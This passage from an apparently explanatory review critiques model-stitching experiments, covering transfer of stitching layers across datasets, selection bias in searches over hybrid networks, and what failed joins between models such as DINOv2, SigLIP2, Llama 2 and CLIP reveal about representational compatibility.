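Finally, one can train the stitching layer on one dataset and test it on another. Mai and colleagues fitted stitching layers at block 22 on 1.1 million general images, using final feature matching, and then trained only a linear classifier for each new task.

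| Join after block 22 | fMoW, layer fitted on fMoW | fMoW, layer fitted on general images | iNaturalist, layer fitted on iNaturalist | iNaturalist, layer fitted on general images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 54.7% | 53.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 50.8% | 50.0% | 75.5% | 77.7% |

The general layers did about as well as those fitted to each dataset, so they had not simply learned to classify satellite pictures or moths. Mai and colleagues take this as evidence of a "fundamental alignment" between the models. That may be right, but only two blocks follow the join, and the same result from a join in the middle of the network would support the claim much better. StitchLLM passes a similar test, training on web text and answering benchmark questions, but it has no self-stitch control.

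These checks justify different conclusions for different systems. A working frozen hybrid with a linear stitching layer shows that the source has kept enough information for the task, and that a matrix can make this information usable by the target's remaining blocks. If the stitching layer was also trained without labels and works on new data, the two networks probably organize much of that information in similar ways. Only Mai and colleagues come close to this stronger result, and they have not shown that DINOv2 and SigLIP2 rely on the same features of an image.

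### Counting the bad joins

Published hybrids are also often selected from a larger set of candidates. StitchLLM's rules allow 72 ways to join Llama 2 13B and 7B. Hu and colleagues set aside the 32 small-to-large joins as a group, and their accuracy filter removed another 20, leaving 20. That is plenty for a server that needs intermediate sizes, but 20 out of 72 is a rather low success rate as evidence of how well the two models fit together.

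Searches also make a typical join look better than it is. If the accuracies of possible hybrids followed a normal distribution, the best of 25 would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 500 about three. DeRy trained 25 candidates in one of its searches and ranked 500 by a proxy in the others, while GPTailor tested 500. StitchNet discarded hybrids with low similarity scores without building them. This selection is reasonable engineering, since nobody needs to deploy the average hybrid, but we would need to know how the average hybrid performs to judge whether trained networks are generally compatible.

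SN-Net is more useful in this respect because Pan and colleagues plot all 71 of its networks and show the erratic results with frozen blocks. Mai and colleagues report both directions at six depths for their main pair. Balogh and Jelasity test every pair of layers. Reporting only the best join from each experiment would have made the networks look much more alike.

### What a failed join proves

The two main ways to train a stitching layer have opposite weaknesses. A layer trained on labels can reach the right answer in almost any way, so success is weak evidence that the representations match, and failure should be stronger evidence that they don't. Balogh and Jelasity make this point in defense of the method. Training the layer to match features at the join penalizes errors that might not have affected the target network's output, so success is stronger evidence of a match and failure is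 weaker evidence of a mismatch.

But failures after training on labels are less reliable evidence than this suggests. Mai and colleagues' joins between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 after block 2 worked once they were trained with final feature matching, so the original low scores came from the training. Matching features at the join first, much as SN-Net does, raised accuracy only from 25.1% to 33.1% with SigLIP2 as the target, and lowered it from 38.7% to 35.8% in the other direction.

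Some of the earlier failures could have the same cause. SN-Net's frozen joins had little training and shared their matrices. StitchLLM's joins improved with a bigger stitching layer, and nobody seems to have tried final feature matching on them. Smith and colleagues suspect that some of their own early joins would have worked with longer training. They rightly point out that a failure doesn't show whether training missed a good linear map or no such map exists.

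A self-stitch control can help separate these possibilities. The control has a perfect solution, so if training can't find it, a failure with another network at the same join isn't evidence of incompatibility. Mai and colleagues' controls did poorly at block 6, so low scores for hybrids there would have been weak evidence of incompatibility.

A failure is more informative when the same method works with a different partner. StitchLLM failed to join Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.2 1B but succeeded with TinyLlama, although the tokenizer could still be the cause. The failed joins from CLIP's late layers are the best documented, because other models worked as sources at the same depths with the same training, and CLIP worked as a target. Lost information is therefore a likelier explanation for CLIP's failures than a bad stitching layer.
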